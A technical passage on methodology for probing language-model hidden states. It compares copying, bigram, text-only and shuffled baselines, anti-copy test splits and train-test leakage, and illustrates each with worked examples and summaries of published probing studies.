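When the labels are tokens, the current-label baseline becomes a bigram model, which uses counts of token pairs to predict a token from an earlier one. Copying is almost useless for tokens, so the bigram model is the first serious baseline. It also needs far more data, because a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

In 2023, Pal and colleagues tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, reveals about the next token and the three after it. They used 100,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on, for training and 1,000 for testing. They included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They treated GPT-J's own later output as the correct answer.

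They tried two kinds of linear map. One scored every token in the vocabulary. The other predicted the final-layer hidden state at a later position, which GPT-J's output layer then converted into a token.

Their other methods transplanted the hidden state into a different run of the model. The researchers gave GPT-J a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state of its last token at one layer with the state from the original text. If the original text was "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the model now continued with "New York City", the transplanted state must have contained something that led to this answer. Because a poorly chosen prompt might fail to bring this out, they also trained a prompt for each layer, optimising ten artificial token vectors to make the model's continuation match the original one without changing GPT-J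 itself.

For the token after the next, the learned prompts were right just over 48% of the time and the bigram baseline 20.1%. At the layer where the learned prompts did best, the linear maps were right about 25% of the time and the generic prompt about 20%. Relative to the bigram baseline, the learned prompts have a skill of about 0.35 and the linear maps about 0.06.

Much of the difference between the methods may come from the rest of the model. GPT-J still applies all its remaining layers after the transplant, so the state may contain only the name "Madison Square Garden", with the later layers supplying the city. In the paper's equations, the model also receives the original tokens in between, so its input includes "New" when it predicts "York". The linear maps do not receive these tokens. A stricter baseline would keep the learned prompt and the token "New" but insert a hidden state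 from an unrelated text.

Other results in the paper suggest that the hidden state does contribute. Accuracy for the token after the next peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked in the last. Accuracy for the later token was no higher for multi-token names than for other text, so the result doesn't depend on phrases like "New York". But the forecasts worked best in text that was easy to predict anyway, with accuracy rising from 26% where the model had less than 30% confidence in its next token to 95% where it had more than 90%.

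A bigram model predicts from a single earlier token. A probe that beats it shows that the hidden state reflects more of the context than that token, which is not in dispute for a language model. This result meets the first section's definition of anticipation, but only in the weak sense that includes the document's language and subject. The paper also has no bigram baseline for tokens further ahead.

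A single token can make a probe's results misleading even when the label isn't a token. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens remained in a model's response. In Qwen3-4B's answers to maths questions, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model begins to reconsider, but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without the word. The rise could reflect the model revising its expectations, but the researchers point out that the probe may simply have learned a large weight for "Wait". A baseline that predicts the average remaining length after each token would also jump there.

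### Predictors that read the same text

The strongest baseline receives the same text as the language model, up to position t, but none of the model's hidden states. It can detect the current label, the language and genre, the position in the document and hints about what comes next.

Merzouk and colleagues built such a baseline for a probe that predicts the full length of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to maths questions from the hidden state at the end of the question. The baseline was a linear regression on the question's length and its words, weighting rarer words more heavily. The average error was 58.7 tokens for always predicting the median length, 50.5 for the text baseline and 42.3 for the probe. Simple features of the question thus account for half of the probe's improvement over always predicting the median.

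They also estimated the lowest error a forecast could achieve. Ten new answers to each question varied in length because the model chose tokens partly at random, and on average each was 34.8 tokens away from the median of the other nine. A predictor that uses only the question cannot do much better than this. On a scale from an error of 58.7 tokens to one of 34.8, the probe covers 69% of the distance and the text baseline 34%. The ordinary skill score would understate both because its scale ends at an error of zero, which is not achievable here.

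Forecasts made during the answer needed a different copying baseline. Because the number of remaining tokens falls by one with each token written, this baseline took the estimate from the end of the question and subtracted one for each token. On the same maths questions, its average error was 44.0 tokens, compared with 36.6 for a probe that read every hidden state during the answer. Over 20 combinations of model and data set, the probe's average error was lower by more than a token in 13 and higher by more than a token in five. Later hidden states therefore often add information to the first estimate. This comparison does not test whether they add anything beyond the text written so far, which usually shows when an answer has reached its last calculation.

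In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. A classifier using the model's hidden states did better than one built on BERT, a smaller language model often used to classify text. But the BERT classifier used only the tokens generated so far, while the hidden states also reflect the question. The hidden-state classifier did well before the model had generated anything, so access to the question may alone explain its lead.

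A probe that beats one text-only baseline could still be matched by a stronger one, because a text-only predictor with unlimited ability could repeat the language model's computation. Suppose that, in the three-topic texts, the sentences followed by the same topic only 70% of the time are those that mention another topic in passing. A text-only predictor that detects these mentions has a log loss of 0.837 bits, the same as the probe's, while one that detects only the main topic has a log loss of 0.884 bits.

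Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline measures how much easier it is for those particular predictors to extract the later label from the hidden state than from the text. If the baseline only counts words, a stronger text-based predictor might still match the probe. If a much smaller language model reading the same text does as well as the probe, the prediction needs little that is specific to the larger model. Even if the probe clearly outperforms a strong text baseline, that doesn't show that the larger model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention, such as the steering that changed models' rhymes in *What's the Plan?*.

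### Do the response-planning baselines exclude the prompt?

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, claim that models plan aspects of their whole response before writing the first token. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal chosen for a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would rightly accept or reject a factual claim. The predictions for length and steps correlated with the true values, and predictions of the other four properties beat random guessing.

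The researchers used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so the prompt alone determines the response. We don't know how easily a predictor without access to the model could forecast the response from the prompt.

Random guessing doesn't control for cues in the prompt. Because the researchers balanced the classes, it is equivalent to the label-frequency baseline and removes only the advantage of common answers. A hard maths problem calls for more steps, and an open question for a longer reply, whether or not the model has planned anything. Merzouk and colleagues' results show that such cues can matter a great deal for response length, though on different prompts.

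The study also compared the probes with the model's own estimates. When asked how long its answer would be or which animal it would choose, the model did far worse than the probes, which shows that it cannot report everything a probe can extract. The comparison does not test whether the prompt alone would predict the answer, because a model may estimate its answer length badly even when the question's word count would predict that length.

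Dong and colleagues do control for one shortcut. If a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in either French or English, a probe can predict "oui" or "yes" just by detecting the language. They therefore defined planning as information about the response that the next token does not reveal. In the multiple-choice task, they asked for an explanation before the answer so that the first token would not reveal it, but the question remains in the prompt. The probes also worked, less accurately, on other data sets for the same task. This is evidence against reliance on cues specific to one data set, but the probes may still use general cues, such as longer problems needing more steps.

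For several properties, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved later, which the researchers take as further evidence of learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. But accuracy would also rise with depth if later layers merely summarised the question. In the earliest layers, the hidden state at the last token mostly reflects that token, because attention has had little chance to bring in the rest of the prompt.

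None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that the probe's accuracy comes from information already in the prompt. A direct test would be to train the same small networks on representations of the prompt from an unrelated text model, then measure how much the hidden states add. Multiple-choice answers would need the most capable baseline, because a good reader can often predict the model's choice by answering the question, which a word-count model cannot do. If the probe beat only the word-count model, the hidden state might contain no more than the answer, which the model may have worked out while reading the question.

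## Test sets that exclude repeated states

A copying baseline keeps the full test set and measures how many labels copying would predict correctly. The alternative is to test the probe only on pairs where the label changes between the position it reads and the position it predicts. This design has no standard name, and "anti-copy split" is a descriptive term.

### Building the split

A researcher builds an anti-copy split in four steps:

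1. Pair each hidden state h_t with the later label y_{t+k}, and note the current label y_t.
2. Drop every pair in which y_{t+k} equals y_t.
3. Choose whether to drop these pairs from the training set, the test set or both.
4. Recompute chance and all the baselines on the pairs that remain.

The second step compares only the two ends of a pair, so a text that goes from topic A to B and back to A yields a repeated pair at a horizon of two sentences, even though the topic changed twice.

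In the three-topic texts, with a horizon of one sentence, the second step removes 80% of the pairs. Copying the current topic then scores 0%, because the topic changes in every remaining pair. Picking one of the other two topics at random scores 50%, which is the new chance level. Guessing among all three topics still scores 33%, because a third of the guesses go to the current topic, which cannot be correct. Always predicting a forward move scores 75%, because forward moves make up 0.15 of the 0.20 probability of a change.

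This last rule uses only the current topic and the transition table, so a probe that scores 75% does more than copy, but has not shown any anticipation. The current topic gives more information about the next one over the changed pairs (0.77 bits) than over all pairs (0.70 bits), because in the changed pairs it rules out one topic and makes one of the other two three times as likely as the other. Any anti-copy result therefore needs to be compared with the current-label baseline on the same changed pairs.

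### Filtering the training set, the test set or both

If the researcher filters only the test set, the probe has still trained on the original mixture of repeated and changed topics, so its top answer is always the current topic and its accuracy on changed pairs is 0%. The researcher can't learn anything about the hidden state from this score. Even a probe that could detect when the topic has only a 70% chance of continuing would score 0%, because continuing is still the most likely outcome.

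To fix this, the researcher deletes the current label from the probe's answers and ranks only the others. After topic A, that leaves B at 0.15 and C at 0.05, and the same probe scores 75% without retraining. For log loss, the researcher rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.81 bits, against 1 bit for an even guess. The deletion uses knowledge of what the current label is and that it will change, so the researcher must apply it to the baselines too.

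Filtering both the training and test sets avoids the mismatch. The probe then learns that the current topic is never the answer, and scores 75% without help. However, it has only a fifth of the data to train on, which matters when a hidden state has thousands of entries.

Filtering only the training set makes it possible to test the probe on repeated pairs, which are absent from its training data. A probe that relies on the current topic and has learned never to predict it will fail on every repeated pair. A probe could succeed on these pairs if it relies on a direction in the hidden state that encodes the coming topic in the same way whether or not the topic changes. Neither copying nor the transition table would explain that success. Failure would be weaker evidence against such a direction, because a probe with access to both kinds of information may learn to use both.

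### Whether the label changes, and to what

Restricting the test to changes also removes some evidence of anticipation. A forecast has two parts: whether the label will change, and which label will follow if it does. Let c be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it stays the same. By the chain rule, the information that the hidden state adds to the current label is

I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t) = I(h_t; c | y_t) + P(c = 1) · I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t, c = 1).

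An anti-copy split can detect only information about which topic follows a change. In the three-topic texts, this accounts for 0.16 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next topic that remain once the current topic is known. The other 0.72 bits concern whether the topic changes.

An anti-copy split would show no anticipation in the first section's example, although the hidden state there has some. The same topic follows one kind of hidden state 90% of the time and the other kind 70% of the time. Knowing the kind adds 0.05 bits of information about the next topic beyond what the current topic gives, but only about whether the topic will change. It adds nothing on the changed pairs, because forward moves are equally common among the changes after both kinds.

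A researcher can keep this evidence by balancing same-state and different-state pairs instead of dropping one kind. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) did this for a probe that received two hidden states from the same example and judged whether they represented the same underlying state. Half of the pairs did and half did not, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The table applies the same balance to the three-topic texts.

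| Predictor | All pairs | Changed pairs only | Half repeated, half changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current topic | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Even guess between the other two topics | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Best forecast from the current topic | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Best forecast from the two kinds of hidden state | 80% | 75% | 56% |

The last two rows differ only on the balanced set. The best forecast on that set is no change after one kind of hidden state and a forward move after the other. The training set needs the same balance, because a probe trained on the original mixture will still favour repetition after both kinds.

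### The failure with two labels

Suppose the label is the language of a sentence, English or German, and the test set keeps only pairs in which the language changes. If the current sentence is in English, the later one must be in German. A probe can therefore score 100% by detecting the current language and giving the other one. If chance is assumed to be 50%, the hidden states will appear to encode the language of the later sentence.

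Ranking only the other labels makes the problem worse. With two languages, it leaves a single candidate, so even a hidden state of pure noise scores 100%. The second part of the equation is then zero, and any anticipation can only be about whether the language changes. Adding more labels may not solve the problem. If the ingredients in a recipe are almost always followed by the preparation steps, the current label nearly determines which label comes next when the label changes.

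With two labels, researchers can instead test whether the hidden state shows when changes happen. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) composed documents of 48 short sentences. The language alternated between English and German every three sentences, and the topic alternated between house and field every four, with independent random starting points. For each, the label was a timer that counted the sentences since the last switch, from 0 to 2. The topic timer also reaches 3, but the main analysis left those sentences out. They trained linear probes to read the timers from the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence in ten pretrained models, and tested the probes on held-out documents.

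The probes identified the language timer 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and the topic timer 40% to 53% of the time, where chance is 33%. But a timer of 0 means the switch has just happened, so a probe might detect the switch itself. The researchers therefore repeated the test without sentences whose timer was 0. The probes then distinguished timers of 1 from timers of 2 with an average accuracy of 89.3% for language and 59.8% for topic, where chance is 50%. This filter follows the same reasoning as an anti-copy split, dropping the cases that an event in the current sentence could give away.

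A general signal that something changed recently would not explain these results. When the researchers removed the directions that separate the values of the language timer and retrained the probe, its accuracy on the filtered sentences fell to 57.6%. Removing the directions for the topic timer left it at 88.6%.

The timer describes past sentences, but because the schedule is fixed, it also determines what comes next. After a language timer of 1 the next sentence keeps the language, and after 2 it switches. Decoding the timer correctly 89.3% of the time therefore means forecasting the next language equally well, on sentences where copying the current language would be right only half the time. The filtered topic timer gives no such forecast, because the topic changes only after a timer of 3. The language forecast is anticipation in the first section's sense, though counting the sentences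 since the last switch would give the same forecast. Information about later sentences also leaks slightly into the hidden states, because the researchers subtracted each document's average hidden state, which includes later sentences, before splitting the documents.

In all ten models, the relative probability of an English versus a German continuation at the same distance from the last switch depended on whether the language switched every three sentences or every four. Moving a hidden state from timer 1 to timer 2 changed what the probe decoded but had no consistent effect of its own on the continuation.

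### What the filter throws away

Excluding repeated states can remove most of a data set, and what remains is seldom typical of the whole. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models commit to an answer at each step of their reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. In most of the others, it changed only a few times, with long stretches between changes. If a probe had to predict the answer several steps ahead, the test set would leave out every example in which the answer never changed and keep only the steps shortly before a change in the rest, so the result would describe problems on which the model changed its answer.

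The share of repeated labels is worth measuring before running any probe. *From Sight to Foresight* (2026) measured it for questions about where an object will be relative to the viewer. The current relation was also the later one in 92 of 143 questions about first-person scenes and 77 of 142 about driving. Excluding these repeats in an anti-copy split would leave 51 and 65 questions. With 51 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a modest effect.

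The same benchmark shows that numerical labels need a tolerance. Answers to distance questions counted as correct if they were close enough to the true value. Answering with the current distance was close enough in 117 of 143 first-person questions but only 49 of 142 driving questions. A looser tolerance would classify more pairs as repeated and shrink the split further.

Filtering also changes how often each label appears. Suppose two topics come up equally often, but one usually lasts ten sentences and the other lasts two. The first fills five times as many sentences, but when the probe predicts one sentence ahead, the filtered test set contains equally many changes to each topic. A baseline that uses label frequencies from the original texts would therefore overestimate how often the longer topic is the correct label in the filtered set.

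More fundamentally, the filter uses the later label, which no forecaster has. In the three-topic texts, always predicting a forward move is right 75% of the time for a forecaster who already knows that the topic is about to change, but only 15% of the time for one who doesn't.

### Excluding recent labels and near-copies

The basic split still allows a probe to copy a label from slightly further back. If a conversation alternates between two speakers, the next speaker always differs from the current one but matches the one before. A stricter filter drops every pair whose later label appeared anywhere in the last few positions.

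Excluding several recent states works poorly when there are few labels. In the three-topic texts, excluding the last two topics keeps 18.5% of the pairs instead of 20%. But whenever those two topics differ, only one candidate remains, and a baseline given both topics improves from 75% to 78%. Longer windows leave a single candidate more often, until the split fails as it does with two labels.

Tokens have far more possible values, so the window can be longer. The filter then removes most occurrences of words like "the", which recur every few tokens, and the test set shifts towards rarer words. Exact matching also misses near-copies, because a word with a capital letter or a leading space is often a separate token from the plain word.

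One way to find near-copies comes from a study of language model training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used a method called HAPAX, which ignores the training loss at tokens the model could predict by copying an earlier passage. In the basic version, a token counts as copyable if it and the token before it have already occurred side by side in the same context. This rule covered 31.7% of the training tokens.

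The rule treats "National" with and without a leading space as unrelated, although their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) have a cosine similarity of 0.84. The stricter version therefore counts two tokens as a match if their similarity is above 0.3. Both tokens of the earlier pair must match this way. With this version, the share of copyable tokens rose to 52.5%. The researchers treat it as a stress test and warn that a filter this broad may also remove useful examples unrelated to copying.

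For a probe that predicts sentences or paragraphs, the equivalent is to embed the current and later passages with a separate text model and drop pairs whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. No threshold is clearly right. Two paragraphs about the same football match will be similar even if the second reports a new event, so a low threshold removes real developments along with repetition. Reporting results at several thresholds is therefore more informative than reporting them at one.

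### Excluding the majority answer

A related filter removes cases that are easy because one label is very common. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and probes read the hidden state at its last word. One set of probes predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects across all the boxes. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

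Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text. In the paper's example, "not present" is the correct location for 92 of them, so a probe that always gave this answer would score 92%. Tang and colleagues therefore also reported "non-trivial" accuracy, which counts only objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 on this measure (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the named box reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). They conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running record of every box.

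Yet the filtered set has its own majority answer. The example mentions nine objects, three of which end up in the named box, so always answering "no" would be right for six of the nine. The paper shows how misleading this can be with another set of probes, which used the hidden state at the box number in each instruction to identify what that box contained at that point.

| Position of the probe (CodeLlama-13B) | Non-trivial accuracy | Objects present that it found | Its "present" answers that were right |
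|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Last word of the text | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The two accuracies are almost equal, but the probes on the instructions missed most of the objects, and most of their positive predictions were wrong.

Non-trivial accuracy also doesn't control for copying, because it counts objects that never move. In the example, six of the nine objects stay where the first sentence put them. The probes for all boxes failed even with such objects included, so this problem matters more for the probes that Tang and colleagues trained to recover the earlier contents of the named box. As the researchers recognise, the earlier and final contents overlap, so a probe that detects the final contents gets part of the earlier answer right. Scoring only the objects whose status differs between the two would remove that overlap.

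### Similar examples in training and test

Dropping repeated labels removes repetition between a text's present and its future, but repetition between the training set and the test set needs a separate remedy. In the three-topic texts, a probe trained on some documents and tested on others still scores 80% by copying. An anti-copy split that assigns positions at random, meanwhile, puts nearby positions from the same text in both the training set and the test set. When the probe predicts five sentences ahead, a single lasting change from A to B produces five changed pairs, all with the same two labels and with hidden states from consecutive sentences. The number of separate changes is therefore a better guide to the sample size than the number of pairs.

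This leakage can be serious in studies that predict brain activity from language models' hidden states. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) compared random splits with splits that kept neighbouring samples together. Under the random splits, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity less accurately than a model with no linguistic content, which represented only that samples from the same passage resemble each other and differ from those of other passages. The choice of split also nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Layer scores under the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another.

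*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such studies, offers a third option, which keeps neighbouring samples together and discards those at the boundary between training and test data. Scores fell when the researchers moved from random to contiguous splits, and trimming the boundaries reduced the remaining leakage. A text probe can also leave a gap between the two sets, using the autocorrelation of the probed layer to guide its length. But a gap cannot remove similarity that spans the whole text, so it is safer to put each document entirely in one set.

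Leakage can also push a score below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect conflict between a passage and information the model learned in training. Each example came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The test item was then nearly identical to a training item with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give it the training item's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, against about 0.5 for guessing. When both versions of each example were kept in the same set, accuracy at that layer rose to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88.

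Whether the error raises or lowers a probe's score depends on how the related items' labels compare. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects in probes trained to tell which of two replies people preferred. A probe that scored single replies was right only 21.75% of the time, because 74% of the test replies had their opposite-label partner in the training set. Another probe used the difference between two replies, and the data contained every difference twice, the second time with its sign and label reversed. Because of how the probe was built, fitting one version also gave the right answer for the other, which raised its score to 84.5%.

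A random split can make a forecasting probe's score too high or too low. When the label is a topic, neighbouring positions usually share it, and a random split inflates the score. When the label is whether the topic is about to change, the last sentence before a change may closely resemble the one before it but has the opposite label. A random split could then make the probe fail on the sentences just before a change, which matter most.

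A split should group examples by whatever makes them alike, which is not always the document. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the examples were questions about scientists, and several could concern the same person. A neural-network probe for errors in Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when each person's questions were kept together. A second detection method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908 on the same questions. How much leakage inflates a score therefore depends on the probe as well as the data, so leakage can distort a comparison between two methods.

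Keeping all variants of an item on the same side of the train-test split sometimes has a negligible effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in reasoning, with and without keeping the variants of each problem together, and found AUROC differences of at most 0.003 in five models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a moderate effect for probes on the vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score each vocabulary token. Under a random split, 37% of the test tokens in a target category had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping the variants together lowered the median balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy across classes) from 0.874 to 0.841.

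Grouping removes only the kinds of similarity that the researcher chooses to group by. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which sorts purchase records into categories, random splits overstated the accuracy of word-based classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points compared with splits that kept identical item descriptions together. Even the grouped splits left near-duplicates and shared brand names in both the training and test sets. News reports copied from the same agency or documents filled in from the same template would cause a similar problem for a text probe. A search for passages with similar embeddings can find many of them before the split.

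## Shuffling which states count as neighbours

Shuffled adjacency keeps every hidden state and every label but breaks their true pairing or order. The researcher repeats the analysis on the shuffled data and compares the two results. If the score stays the same, it did not depend on anything the shuffle broke. A drop in the score is harder to explain, because most shuffles break several relations at once.

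### Four ways to shuffle

| Procedure | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pair each hidden state with a label from another document | The hidden states and the frequency of each label | Every link between state and label, including persistence, language and subject |
| Pair each hidden state with the label of another sentence in the same document | All of the above, plus whatever the whole document shares | The distance and direction between the two sentences |
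| Permute the order of the stored hidden states in each document | The set of states in each document | Which states are neighbours, and the sequence of changes |
| Shuffle the text before the model reads it | The words, or whole sentences if those are the units shuffled | The original order, and with it the hidden states themselves |

The first three procedures use hidden states that the model computed from the intact text, and only the last changes the model's input. In the first three, a stored state from the fourth sentence still reflects the sentences before it, wherever the researcher moves it.

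The researcher must also decide whether to retrain the probe. A fixed probe, trained on true pairs and tested on shuffled ones, may lose accuracy because its predictions no longer fit the data. A retrained probe is the fairer baseline because it measures how well the label can still be predicted once the relation is gone. When the text itself is shuffled, a fixed probe may also do worse because the hidden states are unlike any in its training data.

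### What copying scores after a shuffle

In the three-topic texts, copying the current topic correctly predicts the next sentence's topic 80% of the time. If the later topic is instead taken from an unrelated document, copying is right 33% of the time. A retrained probe does no better, because the hidden states carry no information about the unrelated document's topic.

Pairing within a document gives a very different result. Suppose each document has five sentences, and the researcher pairs each sentence with another chosen at random from the same document. Of the ten possible pairs, four are one sentence apart, three are two apart, two are three apart and one is four apart.

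| Distance in sentences | Number of pairs | Same topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 65.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 47.9% |

The rate at two sentences is 0.80² + 2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.655, because the topic either stays put twice or leaves and comes straight back. Applying the transition table again gives the other two rates. The average over all pairs is

(4 × 0.800 + 3 × 0.655 + 2 × 0.552 + 1 × 0.479) / 10 = 0.6748,

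so copying is still right about 67% of the time. Permuting the stored states gives the same figure, because any two neighbours in the new order are a random pair from the document. A retrained probe would also learn to copy, since the current topic remains the most likely answer.

The score falls from 80% to 67% or 33%, depending on the shuffle, even though the probe only copies. A gap between true and shuffled pairs can therefore reflect persistence alone. The gap also grows with document length. With fifty sentences per document, most random pairs are far apart and copying is right only 39% of the time, so the gap grows from 13 percentage points to 41 with the same probe. It would usually grow less in real documents, because even distant sentences tend to share a language and genre.

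Randomly pairing sentences within a document also removes the direction of time. Half of the pairs go from a later sentence to an earlier one, so forward and backward moves become equally common. The log loss of the best forecast from the current topic rises from 0.88 to 1.24 bits, partly because the topic persists less and partly because the topic that follows it is no longer predictable.

A more selective shuffle avoids both problems by exchanging later labels only between hidden states that have the same current label. In the three-topic texts, a state on topic A receives the later topic of another state on topic A, so copying the current topic is still right 80% of the time and forward moves are still three times as common as backward ones. The shuffle breaks only the relation between the later topic and whatever the hidden state contains besides the current topic.

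The first section's example had two kinds of hidden state, one followed by the same topic 90% of the time and the other 70%. This table gives the log loss of a probe that can tell them apart.

| Pairs and probe | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.837 |
| Shuffled within the current topic, probe retrained | 0.884 |
| Shuffled within the current topic, probe fixed | 0.935 |

The retrained probe loses 0.047 bits, which is the information the hidden state adds beyond the current topic. The fixed probe loses twice as much because it still predicts 90% and 70% when the true figure is 80% for both kinds. Using the fixed probe as the baseline would therefore double the apparent anticipation.

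This shuffle still breaks links due to the document's language or earlier topics, so these may explain a gap between the real and shuffled results. The researcher can exchange only states that also match in language and earlier topics, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels only among states at the same position, but each extra requirement leaves fewer states to exchange.

### Reordering stored reasoning steps

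In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used the third procedure to study whether models pass through distinct stages as they reason. They compared base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. For each sentence of a written solution, they took the hidden state at the last token and compressed it with an encoder, a small network they trained to do this.

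They then fitted a switching model, which assigns each sentence to one of a few regimes, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next compressed state. Segment persistence is the average number of consecutive sentences in the same regime. Predictive gain is the increase in R² over a single linear rule used for all sentences.

For the control, the researchers shuffled the compressed states within each solution, kept the encoder unchanged and refitted the switching model. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

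| Model | Persistence, true order | Persistence, shuffled | Gain, true order | Gain, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.16 | 1.32 | +0.062 | −0.437 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 6.12 | 2.14 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.20 | 1.96 | +0.075 | −0.341 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 7.98 | 3.04 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B, base | 6.48 | 4.55 | +0.088 | −0.165 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 7.82 | 3.05 | +0.039 | −0.166 |

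The reasoning versions' lead in persistence was larger in the true order than in the shuffled order for all 12 combinations of model and data set. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning and not just on how the hidden states are arranged in space.

The results support that conclusion, but they do not show that one stage prepares the next, because shuffling would reduce persistence in any sequence whose neighbours resemble each other. The five-sentence documents in the example contain no anticipation, yet a topic lasts 2.8 sentences on average in the true order and 2.2 after shuffling.

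For the base version of Llama-8B on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the shuffle reduced persistence only from 3.91 to 3.71 sentences, so nearly all of it must come from something other than sentence order. For example, one regime might cover most of a solution or be much more common than the rest.

The gains in the true order are better evidence of structure beyond copying than the drop in gains after shuffling. A single linear rule can already reproduce the scaled copy baseline, so a switching model that beats that rule has captured more than copying, though perhaps only which regimes tend to follow which. A switching model could match the single rule by using it in every regime, so a negative gain after shuffling reflects a poor fit, and its size doesn't measure how much structure the shuffle destroyed.

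Keeping the encoder fixed does not rule out persistence caused by its training, because the researchers had trained it to give neighbouring sentences similar codes. They therefore trained new encoders to give similar codes to randomly chosen, non-adjacent sentences from the same solution, then fitted the switching model to the sentences in their true order. In the base version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the probability of staying in a regime fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the original encoder had contributed a good deal to persistence. In the reasoning version it fell only from 0.82 to 0.76, and the reasoning versions remained more persistent than the base versions in all 12 combinations. But the new encoders still learned from pairs within a solution, so they could still favour features shared across a whole solution.

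In a separate test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but assigned sentences to regimes at random. The predictions became much worse, which confirms that the rules differ from one another. But the drop in performance overstates how much worse a refitted model would do, as it does when a fixed probe is tested on shuffled labels.

### Shuffling the text before the model reads it

Shuffling the text tests whether a result depends on the text's original order. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage had appeared first. Accuracy rose with the distance between the passages and reached at least 70% for those far apart. People who had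 recently read the book showed the same pattern.

A reader could solve this task by reconstructing the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test whether the models did this, the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. They made four shuffled versions, each with 600 pairs of passages. Neither model's accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy on the intact novel, and accuracy still rose with distance.

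The models clearly did not need the plot, though a non-significant difference does not prove that it contributes nothing. Memory of the original book from training would have led to errors on the shuffled versions, so the models must have used some record of where each passage stood in the context.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict position on a sequence of 60,000 random nouns, then tested them without retraining on the shuffled novels and a parliamentary transcript. Random nouns have no plot, so the probes had to learn a signal of position that does not depend on the story. A forecasting probe could use the same signal wherever labels depend on position, and shuffling the sentences would not remove that signal.

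Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, shuffled text to measure how much the order of earlier words helps a model predict later ones. The experiment measured the language model's own perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. It did not train a probe in the sense used here. "Contextual persistence" in the title means the continuing influence of earlier text, not hidden states that stay similar.

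Barenholtz revealed the context before a fixed passage in steps, each reaching further back, and recorded how much each step lowered the perplexity. He then repeated this with all the revealed tokens in random order. The difference between the two reductions, per token, is P(d), where d is the distance from the passage. It isolates the benefit of the original word order.

Across ten collections of text and speech from six language families, P(d) fell roughly as 1/d, with an average exponent of 1.04. With an exponent of 1, the tokens between 10 and 100 positions back contribute about as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000. This equality is only approximate, since measuring the benefit in log probability instead of perplexity gave an average exponent of 1.18.

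The shuffled baseline used sequences of random tokens, whose order carries no information. Perplexity on these sequences still fell with longer context, along a curve much like the one for real text, but P(d) was near zero at every distance. Without this baseline, part of the benefit of longer context would look like evidence of long-range structure.

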